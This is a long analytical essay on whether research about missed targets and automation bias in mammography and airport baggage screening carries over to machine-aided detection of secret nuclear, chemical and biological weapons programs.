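# Applying evidence from mammography and baggage screening to machine-aided detection of weapons programs

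## What screeners and weapons analysts search for, and how machines help them

Screening means searching many cases, nearly all harmless, for the few that contain a target. Radiologists screen mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for cancer, and airport officers screen baggage for guns, knives and explosives. Researchers have studied both jobs for decades, and much of their work is on how often a trained person, with or without a machine's help, looks at a target and lets it pass.

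Analysts who watch for secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs do work that broadly resembles screening. Some work for intelligence agencies, and others for bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards staff check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. They look for indicators, which are observable signs that a program may exist, such as a building, a purchase or a publication. Software already does some of this searching, and governments want it to do more. Whether the lessons of mammography and baggage screening hold for these analysts depends first on what screeners and analysts each do.

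### Three searches, step by step

In Germany's breast screening program, a radiographer takes four images of a woman without symptoms, two of each breast. Two radiologists then independently decide whether the images look suspicious, which is called double reading. If either does find the case suspicious, both readers discuss it in a conference with at least one head radiologist. If they still find it suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through these steps at 12 sites. Of every 1,000 women, about 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy (a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine) and 6 turned out to have cancer.

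A baggage screener has less time and a messier picture. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that the X-ray image of a tray is artificially colored. Orange stands for materials of low atomic number, which include most explosives but also food and cloth. Blue stands for metal, green for materials in between, and black for anything too dense for X-rays to get through. Where objects overlap, the color reflects an average, so a metal object lying across an organic one may show up as a reassuring green. Screeners often take only about six seconds to "clear" or "reject" a bag. A rejection can mean that the screener has seen a threat, such as a knife, or can't tell what is in the bag. In both cases somebody usually opens the bag and searches it by hand.

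The analyst's case has no such fixed format, so this example is invented. Software compares this month's satellite images of a region with last year's and flags a new building. The analyst opens both images, checks that the change is real and not a shadow or a different camera angle, and notes the building's size, fences, vents and power supply. The building might be a vaccine plant, a pesticide warehouse or a weapons laboratory. The analyst can rarely tell which from the images alone, so he or she turns to trade records, publications, intercepted messages or a request for closer images. The analyst then writes a judgment and states how confident he or she is in it. Pierson (2026), who was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government, notes in *Sensing the Threat* that analysts in the US agencies are personally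 responsible for such judgments, which may influence military action or policy.

Analysts would handle a flagged purchase in much the same way. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI could search commercial and scientific data for spikes in orders of growth media (the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes), purchases of DNA synthesis equipment, and researchers' links to places already known as biological risks. An analyst who received such a flag would look up the buyer, the quantity and the stated use, and would often find a company with a legitimate reason to grow microbes. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), points out that peaceful and prohibited biological work are often indistinguishable in form.

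A knife in a bag is the screener's target itself, but an order for growth media is only an indicator from which an analyst must infer whether a weapons program exists.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In all three searches, a person or a machine eventually flags a case or lets it go, and the target is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below cover 1,000 cases, 10 of which contain a target.

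| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 hits | 99 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 2 misses | 891 correct rejections |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of examined cases that really contain the target: here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the reader flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reader correctly leaves alone, 891 of 990, or 90%. (The share of alarms that are real, 8 of 107 here, is the positive predictive value.)

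Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on skill and partly on the decision criterion, which is how much evidence a person or machine requires before reporting a target. Suppose the same reader, with the same skill, decides to flag anything faintly odd. The hits might rise from 8 to 9 and the false alarms from 99 to 250. Sensitivity has gone up and specificity has gone down, but the reader is no better at telling targets from harmless cases. A screener who rejects every bag too cluttered to interpret is also using a lenient criterion. This is reasonable because a hand search takes only minutes, whereas wrongly accusing a government of building weapons has more serious consequences.

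Filling in the table also requires ground truth, an independent determination of whether the target was really there. The German figures show that this can be easy to get for women who are recalled and hard to get for the rest. Radiologists recalled 19,330 women, of whom 2,881 had cancer, which makes 2,881 hits and 16,449 false alarms. These counts don't include the misses, because a woman whose cancer both radiologists overlooked is counted as healthy until the cancer is found some other way.

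### The forms of machine aid

In radiology, computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks or scores suspicious cases for a human reader. The term covers several kinds of help, and weapons analysts could also use another kind that is rarely used in screening.

Software can sort cases by priority. The product in the German study, Vara MG, tagged 57% of all examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with that tag, against 30 seconds on one without any label. Pierson describes a similar use in satellite work, where software picks out sites of possible interest across a crowded landscape so that analysts need not go through every image. In export licensing, according to Smith and colleagues, AI could pick out the straightforward applications for an official who still makes the decision.

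Software can also mark a location. Vara MG has what its makers call a safety net, which shows nothing while the radiologist reads. If the radiologist then calls an examination unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted had cancer. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, so they were clearly not accepting them automatically. In satellite images, change detection outlines whatever differs from an earlier picture of the same place.

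A third form is a score or a message, which products often combine with marks. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* examines a product that highlights suspicious spots and gives an abnormality score from 0 to 100. An alarm from an explosives detector is a score with only two values. A score's usefulness depends on how well the reader knows what to do with it, and Pierson finds the intelligence agencies poorly prepared for this, with little doctrine on how analysts should handle a model's confidence scores.

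Machines can also summarize text for analysts. Each year many governments submit reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and laws under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The reports arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free-form prose. Smith and colleagues think that large language models (AI systems that process and produce text) could extract the facility types and legal references and draft tables for a person to check, though as of March 2026 they knew of no such use in practice. Research on mammography and baggage screening has least to offer here, because a radiologist can always look at the unmarked part of the image, while the reader of a summary sees only what the model kept. The reader could go back to the original, but that would take the time the summary was meant to save.

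All these aids carry the risk of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output. Their plainest example of commission is a case without AI, in which the British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over substantial evidence to the contrary and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. This case is closer to the weapons analyst's situation than a missed tumor is, because the system's wrong output amounted to an accusation.

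The German data contain a possible but weak sign of omission. The software computed its tags for every woman, but only radiologists who chose the AI viewer saw them. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with a "normal" tag, or about 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where neither reader filed a report through the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or about 23 per 100,000. Perhaps the tag made some readers less careful. But the numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two groups of women may already have differed.

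### What is in use, and what governments propose

These tools are now in routine use in medicine and aviation. Radiologists in the German study used AI on real patients from July 2021 to February 2023. After statistical adjustment, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with about the same rate of recalls (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). In August 2026, the manufacturer Smiths Detection announced that its software for finding prohibited items had met the US Transportation Security Administration's most rigorous explosives standard for airport checkpoints, according to Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026).

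US intelligence has moved more slowly. In a paper published by the Special Competitive Studies Project in August 2026, Pierson writes that, as of early January, analysts "still scan imagery, identify objects of interest, and assess change by hand". Pierson regards the technology as mature and blames institutions. Classification rules keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining, procurement rules prevent a model from being updated after approval, and analysts who are personally accountable for a judgment prefer to check everything themselves. The paper's best counterexample is Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and taught software to find vehicles and equipment in drone video.

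"Mature" may well be right for vehicles, vessels and missile launchers, which are objects that exist in large numbers and that people can label in thousands of pictures. A clandestine weapons laboratory offers few examples to learn from and has no standard appearance, so success with trucks is weak evidence of how well software would find one. Pierson also stresses that intelligence work needs labeled negative examples. For weapons programs, these are sites that somebody has established to be innocent, and they are not easy to obtain either.

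Plans to use AI against biological weapons are well ahead of the available tools. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the declaration unexpected, with some reason, since the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. The convention still has no verification body and no agreed procedure for weighing a machine's findings. Few details have followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a skeptical post on a disarmament blog, reports that the US delegation submitted no working paper to the meetings in Geneva that December and held a lunchtime event instead. At the event, Under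 Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed uses for AI such as helping states fill in their annual reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening DNA orders. He said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not say how. His closing paragraph called for new thinking on verification but did not link it to AI.

Smith and colleagues judged in March 2026 that AI verification had not got past exploratory discussion. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), BWC member states are negotiating over compliance and verification more generally, one of seven topics for a review conference in 2027, and had five negotiating days left after their August session. The uses DiNanno listed are mostly sorting and summarizing. If they go ahead, whether or not they are called verification,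 people will have to decide what to do with the flags.

### Mechanism, size and remedy

A claim that a screening finding "applies" to weapons analysis may be about a mechanism (why people make an error), an effect size (how much of the error there is) or a remedy (what reduces it). One of these can hold in weapons analysis even if the others don't.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. For baggage, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes it to a shift in response tendency: screeners who almost never see a bomb come to demand more evidence before they reject a bag. That shift is the mechanism, while the effect size is the number of extra misses, measured on particular people with particular images. Many airports counter the effect with threat image projection, in which software inserts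 pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real baggage, so that screeners see targets more often and get regular feedback. If weapons analysts' criteria shift in the same way, they might still miss few extra programs, because they have weeks for a case rather than six seconds. Or they might miss many, and threat image projection might not help them, because nobody has a stock of convincing fake weapons programs to insert into the files.

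Effect sizes seem to be the findings that transfer least well from baggage screening to weapons analysis. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport screeners a simulated X-ray task with automated explosives alarms of varying quality. The alarms helped only a little where the screeners did well unaided, but the better alarm systems helped a great deal where they did worse. If the benefit of an aid varies that much within one profession and one task, we can learn almost nothing from a percentage improvement among baggage screeners about how much an aid would help weapons analysts, whose unaided performance is mostly unknown.

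Officials want to borrow remedies from screening. Pierson holds up radiology as the model and recommends that automated detection become the default for satellite images, with manual scanning only where a case demands it. The German program did not go that far, because its radiologists still read "normal" examinations, though they could do so quickly. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group and 15% fewer recalls. This result is encouraging for breast screening, but it depends on knowing how few of the cancers that radiologists found were in "normal" examinations (20 of 1,679 in the AI group). A satellite agency would need the corresponding number for weapons sites before it could claim the same.

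There are three views on how well findings from mammography and baggage screening apply to weapons analysis. The first is that they apply because they come from the way human attention and judgment cope with rare targets, whatever the target is. The second is that they do not, because a screener searches a picture for an object, while an analyst draws inferences from ambiguous evidence about a state that may be hiding something. The third is that neither argument can settle the matter, and researchers have to test each task with its own analysts and tools. The disagreement is over four questions: how rare weapons programs are among the cases analysts examine, whether analysts ever learn whether they were right, how deliberate deception affects the evidence, and whether a second reader helps.

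## The view that rare-target findings apply in every field

Radiologists and baggage screeners have little training in common, yet both seem to miss more targets when targets are rare, and so do students who search for letters on a screen. Many psychologists conclude that these errors are common to human search in general. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, assumes that the "human visual search engine" is the same in experts and novices, which is why an experiment on students can lead to advice for hospitals. Donnelly, Hillstrom and Mestry take a similar view in a guide for security practitioners written for CREST, a British research center on security threats. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, list military surveillance with airport security and radiology as work in which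 people search for rare targets.

If this view is right, weapons analysts will, much like radiologists, demand more evidence, stop looking sooner and rely on their software when targets are rare, so agencies can take precautions now. Waiting for proof from studies of analysts could take a long time, because few researchers have run experiments on them, though some at Sandia National Laboratories in the US have.

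### Misses rise as targets become rare

Much of the research goes back to a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Participants looked at gray-scale pictures of semitransparent, overlapping objects, a bit like the contents of an X-rayed bag, and said whether one of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. According to Kunar's summary, they missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

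Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people may miss a rare target because, after pressing the "absent" key forty times in a row, they press it again a moment before noticing the target. To test this, they had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and gave half of them an extra key for changing their previous answer. Participants without the extra key missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, respectively. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence "may not be a generalizable cause of high miss rates".

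Even people who had the correction key missed more tools when tools were rare, with misses rising from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but only ten people had the key, and each saw just 20 tools in the low-prevalence part. A group that small can easily fail to show a real effect, so the result doesn't establish that wrong keypresses explain all the extra misses. If they did, intelligence agencies could ignore the effect, because the conclusion of a report that takes a week to write doesn't depend on a single keypress.

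Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a study using X-ray images of bags. Their participants could also correct themselves, which removed some misses, but they still missed more weapons when weapons were rare. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues reported data that show how much of the effect comes from slips. They asked 24 people to look for a letter T among Ls, and for one particular tumor pasted into real mammograms. When prevalence dropped from 50% to 2%, misses of the tumor rose from 1.8% to 18.5% before corrections and from 0.7% to 10.2% after them. Misses of the letter rose from 19.3% to 39.8% before corrections and from 15.4% to 32.1% after them. Slips therefore account for a bit over 40% of the rise with tumors and about a fifth of it with letters. This supports Fleck and Mitroff's finding that slips contribute to the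 effect, but most of the effect remains after corrections.

Psychologists have since found the effect in many other searches, and several recent papers list examples. Those in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* range from finding a horizontal line among vertical ones to spotting road hazards and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and US Transportation Security Administration officers.

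In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report an experiment in the breast clinic of a Boston hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

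This is the best evidence that the effect occurs among professionals doing their real job, but more than prevalence changed between the two readings. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so the difference in setting should have made the effect smaller. That is plausible, but radiologists in a clinic probably also face interruptions and a queue of other work. Fifteen missed cancers is also a small sample for an estimate about a whole profession.

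Laboratory studies rarely put targets in fewer than 1% of pictures, because participants would have to look at thousands of empty pictures to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from millions of searches in a phone game called Airport Scanner. Detection fell logarithmically, by about the same amount for every tenfold drop in an item's frequency. The curve fitted closely (an adjusted R² of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the rarest items had detection rates that Mitroff and Biggs call "catastrophically low". Players have had the least practice with the rarest items, so the data do not easily separate the effect of rarity from that of unfamiliarity. This may hardly matter for weapons analysts, because an analyst who has almost never seen a clandestine enrichment plant also lacks practice.

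Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The shift did not differ significantly between kinds of image or between novices and professionals, which is probably the best single argument that the effect is a general feature of human search.

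The estimate of 1.8 is less reliable than the direction of the shift. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the rest lacked the necessary data. Few of the studies went below 1% prevalence. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz had found a weaker shift for simulated baggage than for simple shapes, so the lack of a difference between kinds of image may not hold in later studies either. Caruso and colleagues also calculate that a future study's result should fall between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations, so a study of weapons analysts could find almost no shift or a very large one and still be consistent with this literature.

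### A stricter criterion and an earlier end to the search

People who rarely encounter a target seem to want more evidence before reporting one and to spend less time looking.

It is often sensible to require more evidence before reporting a rare target. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have just seen a flying saucer and probably hasn't. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and half of all cases contain a target, the best rule is to report a target whenever the evidence is more probable with one than without. If only 1% of cases contain a target, the evidence has to be 99 times as probable with a target, because there are 99 harmless cases for every real one. At that same 1% rate, the required ratio drops back to one if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

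A strict criterion is a mistake only where misses are much worse than false alarms. Most people would say that misses are much worse in breast screening. Governments have to decide whether overlooking a weapons program is that much worse than making a false accusation, and they can't learn the answer from any search experiment. If analysts turn out to have stricter criteria than radiologists, that alone would not show that the analysts are doing their job badly.

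A change of criterion also explains a result that Fleck and Mitroff had used as evidence against the effect. In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence made no significant difference to how accurately radiologists detected disease in a laboratory. They measured accuracy by the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible criterion. This area stays the same when a reader only moves from one criterion to another. When they reanalyzed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence in a way that fits a change of criterion.

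When targets are rare, "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and people also come to give it faster. In Kunar and colleagues' letter search, participants took 2.9 seconds to report that no target was present at 50% prevalence and 2.3 seconds at 2%. Rich and colleagues tracked people's eyes in 2008 and found that most misses at low prevalence happened because participants stopped searching before looking directly at the target. Wolfe and Van Wert included both changes in one model in 2010.

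The two changes would look different in weapons work. An analyst with a strict criterion sees the unexplained vents on a building and concludes that they belong to a vaccine plant. An analyst who stops early never orders the trade records that would have shown what went into the building. A supervisor reading the file could catch the first mistake but not the second, because the trade records would not be there.

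Having weeks for a case may not keep analysts from ending a search too early. Wolfe and colleagues warned participants who answered too quickly, but misses stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have waited before starting to search, to avoid the warning, and then searched as briefly as before. Analysts could do the same if they leave a file on a desk for a week and spend only an hour on it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was adding bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. It also raised false alarms.

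Psychologists still disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* disputes that people miss rare targets in moving displays because they quit early. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, the effect should be weaker in work that holds people's attention, which may well include piecing together a file on one suspicious site but probably not scrolling through a thousand satellite images of empty desert.

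### How people lean on marks, messages and advice

Kunar and colleagues also tested what happens when software helps with the search. They gave 24 new participants a simulated CAD system that drew a red box on some of the mammograms. Of every 100 tumors, the box surrounded 60, sat in the wrong place for 20 and did not appear for 20. It also appeared on 24% of the healthy images. These are the shares of tumors that participants missed:

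| What the software did | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the tumor | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Marked the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Marked nothing | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At 2% prevalence, the software did more harm when it marked nothing than when it made wrong marks. Participants missed 25.8% of the tumors when it marked nothing, compared with 10.2% at the same prevalence in the earlier experiment, where participants had no software. The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but the difference is large.

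Kunar and colleagues call this overreliance, but it may partly be the low-prevalence effect again. At 2% prevalence, about one marked image in 16 contained a tumor, but only about one unmarked image in 190 did. The software had made targets even rarer among the images it left unmarked, and participants who searched those images less carefully were responding to a real difference. This should worry anyone who wants software to clear satellite images, because the better the software is, the rarer real weapons sites become among the places it clears, and the less reason an analyst has to look hard at any of them.

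One remedy is to hide the marks until the person has searched the image alone. US regulators require radiologists to use CAD in this order, and the safety net in the German breast screening program works similarly. In an experiment by Kunar, 20 students searched 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start and 1,000 with the marks hidden until they had answered once. One image in ten had a tumor. The students missed 29% of tumors when they saw the marks from the start and 21% when they searched first, with no significant difference in false alarms.

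The remedy made students more likely to miss tumors that the software had marked correctly. Students who searched first missed 11% of these tumors, compared with 6% for those who saw the mark immediately. Apparently, they were more willing to overrule a correct mark once they had committed to an answer.

Oddly, the benefit came mainly from images on which the software had marked the wrong place. The students' second look averaged about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they can't have searched the whole image again carefully. Kunar thinks they probably trusted the box as a sign that they had missed something. They only had to answer "present" or "absent", so a student who switched to "present" because of a box around healthy tissue got credit for finding the tumor. Such a mistake might turn out well for a woman whom the clinic recalls for more tests. But an analyst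 who concludes from the wrong building that a country has a secret program may send inspectors to a vaccine plant, and the country will then have a good argument against the next inspection request.

Searching first raises another worry, because Du-Crow and colleagues found from eye movements that people covered less of an image on the first look when they knew that CAD would follow. In Kunar's data, the later marks more than made up for any such carelessness. When students could choose whether to see the marks, they looked at them on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of tumors, against 26% with automatic marks, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

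Perhaps people follow a red box because they can't help looking at it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with text beside the image. In four experiments, 152 people without medical training searched mammograms, 10% of which contained a tumor. Some saw the message "Cancer Present" and others "Cancer Likely". Some saw a message only when the software flagged a possible tumor, while others also saw an all-clear on every remaining image.

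People still relied on the software. Overall, they missed more tumors when it raised no alert and raised more false alarms when it did. The difference in misses was larger when every image carried a message, so an explicit all-clear seems riskier than no message. Participants missed the fewest tumors with the plain message "Cancer Present" and no all-clears. One of the four experiments found the opposite, with more misses under "Cancer Likely" than under no message, and Patterson and Kunar have no good explanation for it. The study also had no group that worked without messages. Even so, the result matters for weapons analysis, because much of the software output analysts get is text and scores. The German program's "normal" tag is also a kind of all-clear.

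The participants described so far were all amateurs, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists. They graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

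These numbers don't measure the damage done by bad advice, because the radiologists never graded the mammograms without advice, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The right suggestions presumably raised the 82.3% and the wrong ones lowered the 45.5%, so unaided accuracy may lie somewhere in between. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than the systems in clinical use make, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions resist wrong advice better. US intelligence analysts, who are personally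 accountable, might therefore do better than these radiologists.

Sánchez also describes a smaller study that does include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the software had missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had chosen a set with unusually many software errors, so the result is weak evidence of how often such misses happen in a clinic. But it shows that professionals, too, can miss more cancers when software fails to flag them than when they read without software.

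In another trial in Sánchez's review, physicians reasoned about written cases instead of searching images, which is closer to what weapons analysts do. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, and they could consult suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the experimenters had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. In a separate experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert. People may therefore be relying on advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. That strengthens the case for applying the findings to weapons analysts, since they take advice all the time.

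### Screeners who ignore alarms

Airport screeners can make the opposite mistake. Hügli and colleagues compared three versions of an explosives detector that draws red frames on the X-ray image. The figures come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the Swiss research center that ran the study. An alarm counts as followed if the screener then reported a target.

| Detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners followed |
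|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as alarms were real. This worked badly for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and look like any other lump of organic material. With the detector that caught 86% of explosives, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so screener and machine together found fewer than the machine had flagged alone. Hügli and colleagues call this a cry-wolf effect. Screeners still followed correct alarms more often than false ones, and they dismissed most of the false ones.

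Explosives are rarer at real checkpoints than in the experiment. Only 1% to 2% of airport X-ray images contain them, even with test items included. At that rate, between 4% and 8% of the 86% detector's alarms would be real. If screeners still complied with alarms in proportion to the share that were real, they would dismiss nearly all alarms. CASRA therefore recommends that when fewer than half of alarms are real, screeners should be clearly instructed to send every flagged bag for a second check, or the machine should send it automatically. A weapons agency can't send inspectors to every flagged warehouse, but it could perhaps order another satellite image of each.

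The screeners trusted their software too little and the radiologists trusted theirs too much, which seems to conflict with the view that the same errors occur in every field. Both errors can be explained if people trust a machine about as much as its record seems to justify. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, while most of the screeners' alarms were false. Patterson and Kunar's participants relied on alerts that were right only 18% of the time, but they got no feedback during the test and had little chance to learn how often the alerts were wrong. So the view predicts that weapons analysts' trust in software will depend on the successes and failures they have seen, not that they will trust it too much.

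An alarm for one kind of target can also make people more likely to miss another. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same lead author, in which 112 professional screeners used a detector built to find only explosives. In some bags, it framed a harmless object while a knife lay elsewhere in the image, and screeners who saw such frames missed more knives. Similarly, software built to find signs of nuclear work could draw an agency's analysts away from signs of chemical work in the same images.

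### Targets with a known answer

In nearly all of these experiments, the target was visible on the screen and the experimenter knew the right answer, either because someone had pasted the tumor into the mammogram or the knife into the bag, or because a biopsy had confirmed the cancer. The clinic study gave radiologists the most information, with at least four images per case and earlier mammograms for almost half the cases, but even there a radiologist who had missed the cancer could look again and see it. The experiments show that people overlook or dismiss things they could have recognized, but not how people behave when even a careful look can't settle the question, such as whether a building is a pesticide warehouse.

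In 2017, Kunar and colleagues tested a somewhat vaguer target, and the effect of rarity became less regular. Participants looked for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign, instead of one familiar tumor. Rarity still raised misses of the cancerous masses, from 8.5% to 20.0%. False alarms should have fallen if participants had become stricter, but they did not (they were 10.8% when masses were common and 13.1% when they were rare). When the researchers added CAD marks, rarity no longer made a reliable difference to misses. Instead, participants reported masses in nearly half of the healthy images that carried a mark, which made false alarms the main problem in this experiment. If the targets in weapons analysis are vaguer still, agencies that prepare only for misses may be overlooking the more serious problem of false alarms.

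The benefits of machine help may not carry over either. AI support raised cancer detection in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, but Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, with 50 physicians. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests an explanation that the trial did not test: a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot, while checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Similarly, an analyst can check in a minute whether a flagged building is really there, but would have to do most of the analysis to check whether it belongs to a weapons program.

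## The view that judging weapons programs is a different kind of task

An analyst who has found a building still has to decide what it is for. People who doubt that screening research applies to weapons analysis think this decision is most of the job, and that experiments with mammograms and baggage provide little evidence about it.

A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like and chooses between two answers, but an analyst has to come up with the possible answers before comparing them. If a company buys a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes), the analyst has to think of the brewery, the vaccine plant and the weapons laboratory, and may never think of the right explanation. The analyst's evidence also comes from many sources, some of them wrong, whereas an X-ray is at least a true picture of the bag. Radiologists can draw on a great deal of research about how tumors grow, but there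 is no comparable theory of how governments build weapons in secret. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) judged that US agencies were far stronger in "situational logic" (reasoning from the details of one country) than in theory that compares many countries.

The lack of theory is easy to overstate, at least for nuclear weapons. Physics allows only a few practical ways to enrich uranium, and engineers know roughly what the machines require. It is much harder to work out what a government intends to do with its equipment.

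### Analysts as doctors

Writers on intelligence have long compared analysts with doctors. The historian Walter Laqueur did so in *The Question of Judgment* (1983), arguing that both use signs and symptoms to infer something they usually can't observe. Heuer preferred this comparison to the popular picture of analysis as a jigsaw puzzle, because a piece of intelligence, unlike a puzzle piece, may fit in several places. A good doctor thinks of several illnesses that could explain the symptoms and orders the tests that will tell them apart.

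Heuer also cites research on how physicians make diagnoses. Those who said they relied mainly on collecting data thoroughly were significantly less accurate than those who used other strategies, such as forming hypotheses and testing them. More thorough histories and examinations did not make diagnoses more accurate. The physicians were describing their own habits, which people often do badly, so I would want better evidence. But if analysts are similar, software that brings them more flagged buildings and purchases may do little to improve their final judgments.

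Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, and Jonathan Clemente, a physician, examined the limits of comparing intelligence analysis with medicine in *Improving Intelligence Analysis by Looking to the Medical Profession* (2005). They acknowledged that doctors and analysts face different types of problem, since a doctor usually explains a complaint that the patient already has, while an analyst may have to warn of something that hasn't happened. Doctors also know more about causes, can trust their information more, and find out more often how a case ended. But Marrin and Clemente argued that doctors face similar difficulties in parts of medicine. In preventive care they judge the risk of illnesses that patients don't yet have, with a rare disease they may know little about the causes, and some patients lie to them.

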